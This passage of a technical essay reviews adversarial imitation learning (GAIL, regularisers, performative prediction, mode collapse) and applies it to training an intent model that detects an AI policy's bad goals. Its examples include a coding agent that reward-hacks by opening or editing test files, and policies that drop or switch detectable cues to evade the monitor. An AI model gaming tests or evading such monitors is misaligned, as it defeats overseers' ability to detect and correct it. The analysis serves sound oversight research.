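Imitation adds a complication that the one-number game lacks. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, wrote the training of GAIL as a pair of differential equations, treating each update as infinitely small. With D again as the estimate that a situation and action came from the expert, they read

dD/dt = ρ_E / D − ρ_π / (1 − D)
dπ/dt = d_π(s) · A(s, a)

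where d_π(s) is how often the policy visits situation s, and A(s, a) is how much better action a does there than the policy's average choice, counting both the discriminator's reward and the entropy bonus. Training can come to rest only where both right-hand sides are zero.

The desired outcome is a policy equal to the expert's, with D at 0.5 everywhere. At that point the first equation is zero, but the second generally is not. Once D is the same everywhere, the discriminator no longer rewards any action over another, but the entropy bonus still rewards variety, so the policy drifts away from the expert's even if it starts there exactly. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy, even with unlimited data and network capacity. Without the entropy bonus the match would be an equilibrium, but they keep the bonus because it encourages exploration and limits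 overfitting.

Suppose there is one situation with two actions, the expert picks the first 90 per cent of the time, and the entropy bonus has a weight β of 0.1. The two sides are then in balance when the policy picks the first action about 86 per cent of the time. At that point the discriminator outputs 0.51 for the first action and 0.41 for the second, so it can still tell the expert and the policy apart a little. In this case the theorem describes a resting point that has moved, and a moderate bonus moves it only slightly. This shift and circling can each occur without the other.

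In an intent-penalty loop, the task reward is a much stronger force of this kind. It keeps pushing the policy towards the highest-reward behaviour even when the intent model flags nothing.

#### The controller

Luo and colleagues took their remedy from control theory, in which engineers add a term to a system's equations to steer it to a chosen state. They add −k(D − 0.5) to the discriminator's equation, which pulls its output towards 0.5 with strength k. The term they add to the policy's equation cancels the remaining effect of the entropy bonus, so that matching the expert becomes an equilibrium.

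They prove stability in what they call the one-step setting, which ignores the effect of an action on later situations. Each combination of situation and action then has its own two equations and can be studied alone. Near the match, the discriminator's output returns to 0.5 at a rate of 8pe + k, where p is how often the situation arises and e is the probability that the expert takes that action in it. Even without a controller (k = 0), the discriminator has some damping, in proportion to how often the expert takes that action in that situation. For behaviour that the expert almost never shows, this damping almost vanishes, leaving little besides k. This agrees with the one-number game, where the instability lay in directions that the demonstrations never take.

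The policy's term cannot be used in practice because it requires the expert's action probabilities, which the method is trying to learn. Luo and colleagues therefore control only the discriminator, by subtracting (k/2)(D − 0.5)² from its objective, and say that this version has no convergence guarantee even in the one-step setting. Their equations also leave out the finite size of real updates. In the one-number game, finite updates turn the circle into an outward spiral.

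It still works well on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to make simple bodies walk, hop or swim. These are the average returns, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | GAIL with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,465 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
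| Swimmer | 298 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
| Walker2d | 2,631 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

The controller improves the averages slightly and greatly narrows the spread. Luo and colleagues also added it to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a more efficient descendant of GAIL. The swings in return during training shrank about tenfold on Ant and more than threefold on Walker2d. By the end of training, the distance between the situations visited by the policy and by the expert had fallen by more than half on all five tasks. The gain in speed varied. To reach 95 per cent of the return, the method needed 60,000 updates instead of 510,000 on Hopper, but 410,000 instead of 430,000 on Walker2d.

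The results were less consistent on five Atari games. The controller raised the score on Hero from 13,943 to 23,913, where the expert scored 27,814. The score fell slightly on Seaquest. On Pong, it stayed near 0 with or without the controller, while the expert scored 21, so a steadier discriminator is evidently not enough for a policy to learn Pong.

The working version does not change the policy's objective, so matching the expert is still not an equilibrium in any of these experiments. The improvement must come from damping the discriminator, so the results are evidence that circling was hurting GAIL. They provide little evidence of how much harm the entropy bonus does.

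#### Earlier proofs

Several earlier papers proved that GAIL converges, and Luo and colleagues set out the assumptions behind each proof. Chen and colleagues showed that it reaches a stationary point, but the policy doesn't necessarily match the expert there. Others proved that the policy comes to match the expert, but only for independently drawn samples in environments with linear structure, or for strongly concave objectives, which curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Real training meets none of these conditions. An agent's successive situations depend on one another, and a neural network's objective has flat stretches and many separate peaks.

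### Refitting a model to data that react to it

An overseer might completely refit the intent model to the policy's latest behaviour each round instead of updating it with gradient steps. Research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict, covers this case. For example, a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky makes them more likely to default.

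Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found when repeated refitting settles. Let w stand for the model's parameters. The data are ε-sensitive if changing w by some distance moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times that distance. (They measure the movement as the least average distance that one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.) Two properties of the loss also matter. Its strong convexity m is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum, and its smoothness L limits how fast its gradient can change when the parameters or the data change. Each refit then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εL/m. If

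ε < m / L

that factor is below 1, and refitting converges to a single stable model, which further refitting leaves as it is.

For the squared loss, m and L are equal, so the bound is 1. Suppose a model predicts a single number w, the outcome is then 1 + εw, and refitting sets the next w to that outcome. Starting from 0, the predictions with ε = 0.5 are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1.5 they are 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and keep growing. If the outcome moves in the opposite direction to the prediction, as when someone avoids detection, it is 1 − εw. With ε = 0.5 the predictions are then 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, approaching 0.67. With ε = 1.5 they are 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44, swinging back and forth by growing amounts in the same outward spiral.

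#### What sensitivity means for an intent penalty

Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation that closely resembles an intent penalty. They fitted a classifier to credit records for 18,357 people to predict default. Applicants could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, with a quadratic penalty on the change. Each applicant's best response is to move those features from x to x − εw, where w is the classifier's weights and ε sets how far applicants move. This doesn't change whether the applicant defaults, just as a policy can drop a cue and keep its goal. Repeatedly refitting the classifier converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was large.

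Here ε measures how easily the policy can change its behaviour. If the penalty also carries a weight λ, the best response becomes x − ελw, and the sensitivity is ελ. An intent-penalty loop therefore moves closer to the bound when the policy can easily drop the cue, when the penalty is heavy, and when the policy trains for a long time between refits, which lets it respond fully. The coding agent can very easily stop opening the test file, and λ had to exceed about 1.7 before the penalty outweighed the benefit of cheating. Deterrence requires a high λ but stability requires a low one, and the two ranges may not overlap. A KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, makes every change of behaviour harder and so lowers ε.

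The one-number game has the same structure. If the overseer fully refits the discriminator each round, its slope becomes θ/κ. If the policy responds to a slope of ψ by moving to −εψ, the next slope is −(ε/κ)ψ. When κ is 0.5, the swings shrink by a fifth each round if ε is 0.4 and grow by a fifth if ε is 0.6. The gradient penalty works here because it provides the strong convexity.

Some responses have no finite sensitivity. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so refitting produces 1, 0, 1, 0 indefinitely. A policy with two ways of cheating could behave similarly, using the first until its penalty exceeds the penalty on the second, then switching. An intent model fitted only to the latest batch would then learn the cue for the second and lose the cue for the first, and the policy would switch back.

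The condition is easier to meet if some of the data doesn't react to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data is unaffected, refitting tolerates a sensitivity 1/(1 − α) times as high. With half of the data fixed, for example, the sensitivity can be twice as high. Labelled episodes from before the run would work as fixed data.

#### How far the condition applies

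Perdomo and colleagues proved that dropping any one of their assumptions can prevent refitting from ever converging. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that no guarantee remains if one of them fails. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so for a realistic intent model the theorem gives no guarantee at any sensitivity.

A loop that fails the condition can still converge. In the credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues also tried a single gradient step per round instead of a full refit. None of the sensitivities they tested was low enough for the corresponding theorem to guarantee convergence, yet training still converged at the smaller ones. The bound covers the worst problem with a given m and L, and most problems are milder.

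When each refit uses a finite sample, the proof requires ε to be below half the earlier bound, and it guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point. The number of samples needed per round also grows exponentially with the number of features, so this part of the theory offers no practical guidance for transcripts with thousands of words.

The loop may also settle on an intent model that is useless to the overseer, while some agents still have bad goals. If agents with good and bad goals have all learned to behave identically, the model goes back to assigning even odds to good and bad goals on every episode, and refitting it doesn't change those odds.

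### Evidence that such loops can settle

Much of the negative evidence about adversarial training is from before 2019, and the method has improved since. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative adversarial networks no longer deserve their reputation for being hard to train. It replaces the usual loss with one that scores each generated image relative to a real one, and adds gradient penalties on both real and generated images. It proves that training with this loss and both penalties converges near the equilibrium, and that without the penalties it sometimes doesn't.

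Their test on a set of images with 1,000 equally common types separates the effect of the loss from that of the gradient penalty. With a penalty on real images only, training diverged early under both the old and new losses, and no penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 prevented this under the new loss. With penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable under both losses, but the model produced only 693 of the 1,000 types under the old loss and all of them under the new one.

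That first result guarantees convergence with a penalty on real images alone, but only near the equilibrium. Huang and colleagues found that early in training the discriminator's slope on generated images exploded, because the penalty on real images hardly constrained it. For an intent model, the equivalent precaution would be to limit its steepness on the current policy's episodes as well as on the labelled examples.

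A stable loss let Huang and colleagues drop most of the special tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading image generator, and use a simpler, more modern network. On a standard set of faces, the new system scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 on a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. Huang and colleagues had not tested the system on large text-to-image tasks.

This is good evidence that two competing networks can settle, but the setting is favourable. The real images never change, the generator gets an exact gradient through the discriminator, and its images don't affect which inputs it receives next. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has none of these advantages, except that in imitation learning the demonstrations are fixed.

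A closer parallel comes from work on process reward models, which judge whether each step of a piece of reasoning is correct. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two language models against each other. One is rewarded for rewriting correct steps of mathematical solutions into subtly wrong ones that the other accepts. The other is rewarded for judging correctly. Both are trained with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

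Another remedy is to change the form of the update. If g_t is the gradient at step t, an ordinary step follows g_t, whereas an optimistic step follows 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates from the latest change. Each learner in a circling pair then responds partly to where the other is heading. In the one-number game with η = 0.1, optimistic steps reduce the distance from equilibrium to about 0.6 of its starting value after 100 steps, without a gradient penalty.

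Juneja and colleagues state a theorem that their regularised game converges to a unique equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor per step. They argue that this follows because the KL penalty and entropy bonus make each side's objective strongly concave in its own policy. That would be enough if the two sides had exactly opposite interests, because their effects on each other would cancel. Their interests are only partly opposed in this game, so the regularisation also has to outweigh the effects that don't cancel, and Juneja and colleagues don't show that it does. A second gap is that the objectives are concave in the probabilities that the models assign, while training adjusts network weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this second gap in a footnote and do not claim that training finds the equilibrium.

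Luo and colleagues find that GAIL cannot settle at the expert's policy because of the entropy bonus, while Juneja and colleagues find that the bonus helps the two learners settle at all. These findings are compatible, since rewarding variety can both damp the oscillation and change where the learners settle.

The experiments give some support to the two remedies, the entropy bonus and optimistic steps. Another language model solved 85.2 per cent of mathematics problems when guided by the trained reward model. Accuracy fell to 80.9 per cent without the entropy bonus in training, 79.2 per cent without optimistic steps, and 78.4 per cent without either. Both components therefore improve final accuracy, but these results do not show whether they do so by preventing oscillation.

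Juneja and colleagues could also label every rewritten step automatically by checking its algebra, numbers and units against a reference solution. So however well one model disguised its errors, the other learned from new labels that depended on neither model. An overseer who refits an intent model has no reference solution for an agent's goal, and would have to use the same few hundred careful judgements in every round.

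## When the learned model overfits or separates too well

An overseer who refits an intent model to the same few hundred judgements in every round may overfit it. Adversarial imitation has long had this problem with small sets of demonstrations. Even if the policy and the discriminator never cycle, the discriminator can make the reward less useful. It may separate the policy from the expert so completely that a nearly correct attempt scores no better than a very poor one. It may also memorise accidental features of the few demonstrations and reward the policy for reproducing them.

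### Perfect separation

Let D again be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a behaviour came from the expert. Early in training, the policy's behaviour is easy to tell apart from the expert's, so D is close to 0 for everything the policy does. Two common reward formulas then give these values.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | −2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.6 |
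| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

With GAIL's formula, −log(1 − D), a hundredfold rise in D from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the reward, so the policy gains almost nothing by improving. With log D, the same rise adds 4.6, but at such low values D may reflect little more than how confident the network happens to be. An accidental difference between 0.0001 and 0.001 changes the log D reward by 2.3, as much as the difference between a perfect match (D = 0.5) and D = 0.05. Many training algorithms also rescale each batch of rewards to a standard spread, which magnifies the tiny differences that −log(1 − D) produces, including the accidental ones.

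*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why near-perfect discriminators are normal in image generation. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images, and so do generated ones, because the generator builds each image from a fairly short list of random numbers. Two such slices almost never coincide over any sizeable part, just as two curves drawn on paper usually meet only at isolated points. The paper proves that a discriminator can then classify practically every image correctly while its output stays constant around almost all of them. A generator that learns from the discriminator's slope therefore gets no information about how to improve, however close the two slices are.

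To test this, they trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, stopped it, and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator reached 100 per cent accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even though the images were remarkably good after 25 passes. With the original loss, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. With an alternative loss based on log D, the gradient grew and became noisier, and following it made the images worse.

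A reinforcement learner doesn't use the discriminator's slope, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a constant reward is just as uninformative. Each update makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward, and because action probabilities must sum to 1, these changes cancel on average if every action earns the same reward. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and supports it with experiments on a policy paused partway through training.

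### Pausing the policy

Diwan and colleagues studied adversarial motion priors (AMP), a descendant of GAIL that trains simulated human bodies to move like people in motion-capture recordings. Its discriminator takes pairs of successive body positions as input. They tested it on walking, with 74 recorded clips as demonstrations.

Diwan and colleagues trained AMP normally for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy but continued training the discriminator. When they ran the fixed policy several times and plotted its rewards, the rewards varied widely, though less so the longer the policy had trained. They attribute this to the discriminator's training data, which covers only the expert's behaviour and the policy's current behaviour. The discriminator's output is arbitrary for any other behaviour, and an update can easily move the policy outside the data. This happens less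 often as the policy approaches the expert.

The plot fits that explanation but doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so any reward would vary somewhat between runs. Without a second reward to compare against on the same runs, it is unclear how much of the variance comes from the discriminator.

They got a clearer result when they paused the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator, as Arjovsky and Bottou had done with images. The discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 steps, and its scores for the policy's motions fell rapidly to zero. They also added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's own motions. The average score fell as the motions moved away from the originals, as it should, but the scores at any given distance varied widely relative to their average.

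Diwan and colleagues call it an open question why adversarial imitation works at all if perfect separation is this easy. They suggest that the policy's changing behaviour may help, since it leaves the discriminator little time to fit any one version perfectly. An overseer who refits an intent model to convergence every round would lose that protection.

### A reward that stays fixed

NEAR replaces the discriminator with a reward that is trained before the policy and then frozen. It adds random noise at one of 50 strengths to the expert's motions and trains a network whose slope points from each noisy motion back towards the original. The network's output, called the energy, is high near the expert's motions and falls smoothly with distance. With heavy noise, the energy falls gradually enough to guide even the policy's clumsy early motions, while light noise produces a narrow peak around the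 expert's. The policy starts training on the energy from heavy noise, moves to lighter noise as its return rises, and moves back if its return falls.

Diwan and colleagues trained both methods five times on each of six motions. The table gives the average error in body position, in metres, and the standard deviation across runs.

| Motion | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
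| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

The methods did about equally well when there were many clips, and NEAR's motions matched the expert's smoothness better in most tasks. With a single clip, NEAR did clearly worse, because it has to learn the whole distribution of the expert's behaviour, which takes more data than training a discriminator to classify.

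Fixing the reward did not make the results more consistent either. NEAR's error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions, possibly because the reward isn't entirely fixed. It changes when training moves to a narrower hill, and the return often dropped at those moments. Adding an ordinary task reward made the later stages of training more predictable, perhaps because that part of the reward never changes. An intent-penalty loop also includes a task reward that stays fixed.

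An energy function measures how far behaviour is from the demonstrations, so as an intent model it would penalise an honest but unusual solution as heavily as a dishonest one at the same distance.

### Limiting how sharply the discriminator separates

Most researchers keep the discriminator but limit how sharply it separates the expert from the policy. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to its inputs, which blurs the thin slices occupied by expert and policy data until they overlap. Suppose that the expert is always at position 0 on a line and the policy at 1. Without noise, the best discriminator gives the policy's position a D of 0. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, D is 0.38, and it rises to 0.47 if the policy moves halfway towards the expert, so the policy now earns more for getting closer. But with the policy at 1, the discriminator can identify the source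 of a single noisy sample only 69 per cent of the time, and this falls to 52 per cent when the policy is 0.1 away from the expert.

A gradient penalty, which damped the circling in the one-number game, also limits sharpness. Researchers usually pick random points between an expert example and a policy example and penalise the discriminator if its slope there differs from a target, normally 0 or 1. Spectral normalisation is stricter, dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. With the usual activation functions, no layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, so their logits can't differ by more than the inputs do.

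*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) limits the discriminator's information instead of its slope. An encoder turns each piece of behaviour into a noisy code, and the discriminator sees only the code. The method caps how much information the code carries about the behaviour. If half the samples come from the expert and half from the policy, telling them apart without error takes one bit per sample, so any cap below one bit rules out perfect separation. At half a bit, even the best discriminator is right at most about 89 per cent of the time. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on the cap when the code carries more information than the cap allows and lowers the weight when it carries less.

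The test used a simulated human body that learned each skill from a single recording, equivalent to about 100 samples. The table shows the average error in joint rotation, in radians.

| Skill | GAIL | With input noise | With gradient penalty | With bottleneck | With bottleneck and gradient penalty | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
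| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck more than halved GAIL's error on every skill except running, which GAIL already did well. Plain noise helped less reliably. The strength of plain noise is fixed in advance, while the bottleneck adjusts its noise to whatever currently distinguishes the agent's behavior from the demonstrations.

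Peng and colleagues also tested whether rewards inferred by AIRL overfit, by inferring a reward in one maze and using it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In a maze with two inner walls, AIRL's reward led to a return of about 0, with or without a gradient penalty, while the expert scored 153. Adding the bottleneck raised the return to 74, and adding both the bottleneck and the gradient penalty raised it to 157. But the bottleneck's noisy encoder reached 62 even with its information cap switched off, and the returns of 62 and 74 both varied by more than 30 between runs. The cap itself may therefore have contributed little in that maze, though its effect was clearer in a simpler one.

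These methods can make the discriminator miss small errors, which leaves the policy with no training signal to correct them. When Peng and colleagues gave the bottleneck a large fixed weight, the policy learned faster at first but ended up performing worse.

Xu and Karamouzas (2021) write in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* that an overtrained discriminator gives every attempt a very low reward, while an undertrained one gives good scores to inaccurate imitation and leaves agents "self-satisfied". The Klask discriminator that Sohm and colleagues trained may have been near the undertrained extreme, since its output barely moved from 0.5 as the peg's distance from the ball changed.

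To avoid both extremes, Xu and Karamouzas average the scores of several discriminators that share most of their layers but have separately initialised final layers. They also use a hinge loss, which stops training the discriminator on any example it already classifies correctly by a set margin. The ordinary loss would keep increasing the discriminator's confidence on such examples indefinitely.

### What half a million agents showed

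The largest comparison of these remedies is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. A team at Google Research trained over 120,000 agents with random combinations of more than 50 design choices. The team then dropped the clearly inferior options and trained another 250,000, with further runs for particular questions. In five of the ten tasks, a simulated body learned to run or walk. In the others, a five-fingered hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations, and human operators supplied a second set for the door and the hammer. The team used 11 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step of each.

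For each option, the team reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. The results therefore compare well-tuned runs and don't show how often an untuned run fails.

Spectral normalisation did best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay close behind. Surprisingly, gradient penalties did no better than dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning but which the team had not seen anyone use in adversarial imitation. Dropout randomly blanks out some of a network's inputs and hidden units during training, and weight decay continually shrinks its weights. Both needed to be unusually strong. Dropout worked best when it blanked out half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay was far stronger than in supervised learning. Agents did excellently on the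 four easiest tasks without any regulariser, so tests on those tasks alone would not show whether one is needed.

Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, about 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The same was true with two regularisers that change only the discriminator's loss. The methods that act inside the network were much less sensitive to the rate. The team suspects that very slow learning acts as a regulariser when nothing else does.

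This may not contradict Heusel and colleagues' proof of convergence for a discriminator that learns faster than the generator, because the proof concerns whether the two learners settle, and a discriminator with only 11 thinned-out demonstrations can also overfit. Learning fast helps the discriminator keep up with the policy but also memorise the demonstrations. Limiting its sharpness addresses both problems, which may be why its speed then mattered less.

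Human demonstrations were harder to learn from than an agent's. On the door and hammer tasks, they required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates. The team concluded that discriminators overfit more easily to the quirks of human behaviour, such as pausing to think or doing different things in the same situation.

The best regulariser on these two tasks treated the policy's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad instead of labelling it all as bad. An intent model would need something similar, since many of the policy's unlabelled episodes may be honest. But this result comes from only two tasks, and the human recordings had other peculiarities. They varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps, and some of the hammer demonstrations seem to have failed.

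The team also tried training the policy to copy the demonstrations before adversarial training. Its performance usually fell quickly once adversarial training began, because the discriminator and the critic (the network that predicts future reward) were still random. In most tasks, this pretraining helped very little in the end. A capable language model paired with a new intent model would start in the same position, so the overseer should train the intent model before its output affects any rewards.

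#### A later test

Chirra and colleagues later tested the same regularisers, with settings taken from the Google study, on three simplified Atari games. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the expert, GAIL scored 0.85 without a regulariser, 0.76 with weight decay, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which had done best overall on the control tasks. With a different reward formula, GAIL scored 0.80 with or without spectral normalisation. The ranking of regularisers evidently depends on the task and the reward formula, so an overseer can't simply adopt the one that works best for robots.

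That other formula came out of an automated search. A language model combined and altered existing formulas, and Chirra and colleagues kept those whose policies came closest to the expert. The winner, with ℓ the discriminator's logit and σ(ℓ) = D, was

r = ½ · σ(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1)

The new formula stays between 0 and 1 and is nearly zero for very poor behaviour. At ℓ = −2, which was typical of near-random play, GAIL's formula still gives 0.13, or 18 per cent of its reward for a perfect match. The new formula gives 0.002, less than 1 per cent of its reward for a perfect match. Policies trained with it generally did better than those trained with the older formulas, in games and control tasks that were not used in the search. Its flat reward for poor behaviour resembles the problem of perfect separation, but did no harm here because most of the policy's behaviour had logits between −1 and 0,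 where the formula still gives better behaviour a higher reward.

### Rewards that depend on when the episode ends

The sign of the reward creates another bias, which no regulariser removes. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive, so the policy gains from every additional step, whereas ending the episode early is better for the policy when the reward is log D, which is always negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* illustrates the first case with two places and a goal. The expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from place 1 to place 2, back to place 1, again to place 2 and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the looping policy's moves, so the best discriminator gives it a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the policy's, which gives a D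 of 2/3 and a reward of 1.10. The move back never appears in the demonstrations and gets a reward of 0. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44, so the policy gets more reward by looping even when the discriminator is correct about every move.

When the reward is log D, suppose a robot walks exactly like the expert for 1,000 steps, with D at 0.5 and a reward of −0.69 per step. With the same discounting, its total is about −69. If it instead stumbles for ten steps with D at 0.01 and then falls, which ends the episode, its total is about −44. That total is higher, so the policy learns to fall over.

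*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns to score this state like any other. If the demonstrations hardly ever include it, the discriminator's output D is low there, and the robot that fell keeps losing reward. At −4.6 per step, its total becomes about −460, far worse than walking. With this fix, the task no longer ends. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the fix also requires a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that adds the absorbing states.

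The Google study confirmed the bias on the five tasks where episodes could end early and longer episodes went with better behaviour. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but adding them removed this advantage. Much of its apparent success at imitation had come from rewarding the agent for staying upright. Chirra and colleagues found the opposite effect on their Atari-like games, where episodes also varied in length. Two formulas that give mostly negative rewards did poorly there, probably because they encouraged agents to end the game early.

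An intent penalty never raises the reward, so if the overseer applies it at every step, it favours short episodes, as log D does. Suppose the coding agent needs 30 steps to fix a bug honestly, the intent model assigns a probability of 0.05 to the bad goal at each step, and λ is 1. The penalties add up to 1.5 and the task reward is 1, so the agent ends with −0.5. An agent that gives up after one step gets −0.05. A single penalty for the whole episode avoids this bias, though the intent model may still assign the bad goal a lower probability when the agent gives up than when it tries.

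### Few trusted labels and small cheats

A policy can learn a great deal from an intent model that classifies perfectly, giving every cheating episode a 1 and every honest episode a 0, provided that the policy produces both kinds. While the coding agent cheats in every episode, every episode gets the same penalty, so the penalty has no effect on what the agent learns until it makes at least an occasional honest attempt. An overseer who has only demonstrations, and trains the intent model to distinguish them from the policy's episodes, faces the original problem of perfect separation.

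Overfitting is harder to avoid. Adversarial imitation depends heavily on how well the demonstrations cover the task, and *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) observes that efforts to use fewer demonstrations increase this dependence. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that a discriminator's early training can be unstable, depending on the number and distribution of demonstrations, and stabilizes it by replacing yes-or-no labels with graded targets.

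An intent model that takes a language model's activations as input can overfit even more easily, because the activations at one point in a text typically consist of several thousand numbers. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can nearly always fit every label, so it would reach 100 per cent accuracy on 300 labelled training episodes even if the overseer had assigned the labels at random.

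The overseer can detect overfitting only with labels kept out of training, which come from the same small supply as the training labels. If the overseer holds back 100 labels and the model gets 90 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 83 and 94 per cent. The policy then trains against the model, including any errors that remain.

The experience with human demonstrations suggests that such a model should be small, slow and heavily regularised. But cheating may consist of a single small step in a long episode. Suppose two coding sessions differ only in one edited line of a test file, which puts them 0.1 apart in the intent model's inputs. With spectral normalisation, their logits differ by at most 0.1. If the honest session gets a probability of 0.5 for the bad goal, the dishonest one gets at most 0.525. For that difference to outweigh a task reward of 1, λ has to be about 40.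 At that weight, equally small accidental differences between honest sessions matter as much as the task does, so the large λ undoes the smoothing from normalisation.

Slow learning has a similar drawback. If an intent model would need 50 updates to learn the cue for a new way of cheating, it would need roughly 5,000 at a hundredth of the learning rate, and the policy gains reward from the cheat in the meantime.

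The distance between two episodes also depends on what the intent model reads. In a list of the files the agent changed, an edited test file stands out enough that even a heavily regularised model can detect it. But the overseer has to know about a way of cheating to choose inputs that expose it.

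## How policies narrow to a few behaviours

Even when the discriminator neither overfits nor separates too sharply, the policy can still learn only a small part of the behaviour it should. Demonstrations often show several distinct ways of doing a task, which researchers call modes. In mode collapse, the policy settles on only a few of these modes. In mode cycling, it switches from one mode to another as the discriminator learns to recognise its behaviour in the first, and may later return to the first.

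### An expert who goes left or right

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use the example of an expert who steers around a tree, going left half the time and right half the time. Suppose the policy always goes left. How serious this is depends on how we measure the difference between the policy and the expert. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

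KL(policy to expert) = Σ π · log(π / π_E)
KL(expert to policy) = Σ π_E · log(π_E / π)

where π and π_E are the probabilities of each route under the policy and the expert. The first formula averages over what the policy does. The policy goes left twice as often as the expert, so the result is log 2, or about 0.69. The second averages over what the expert does, and because the policy never goes right, the result is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the policy and the expert with an even mixture of the two, then averages the results. Here it is about 0.22, and it can never exceed 0.69.

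| Policy | KL(policy to expert) | Jensen-Shannon | KL(expert to policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 0.69 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Left 45%, right 45%, into the tree 10% | infinite | 0.04 | 0.11 |

According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), AIRL minimises KL(policy to expert) and GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Chirra and colleagues derive the same pairing from the two reward formulas. With the best possible discriminator, AIRL's reward is the logit, log(ρ_E/ρ_π). If the expert passes a tree on the left and right equally often, a policy that always goes left earns an average of −0.69. The missing route contributes nothing to that average, because the policy collects rewards only for what it does. Under both methods, a policy can therefore lose half the expert's behaviour without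 a large penalty. Behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's actions, minimises KL(expert to policy). It heavily penalises a missing route but only slightly penalises hitting the tree one time in ten.

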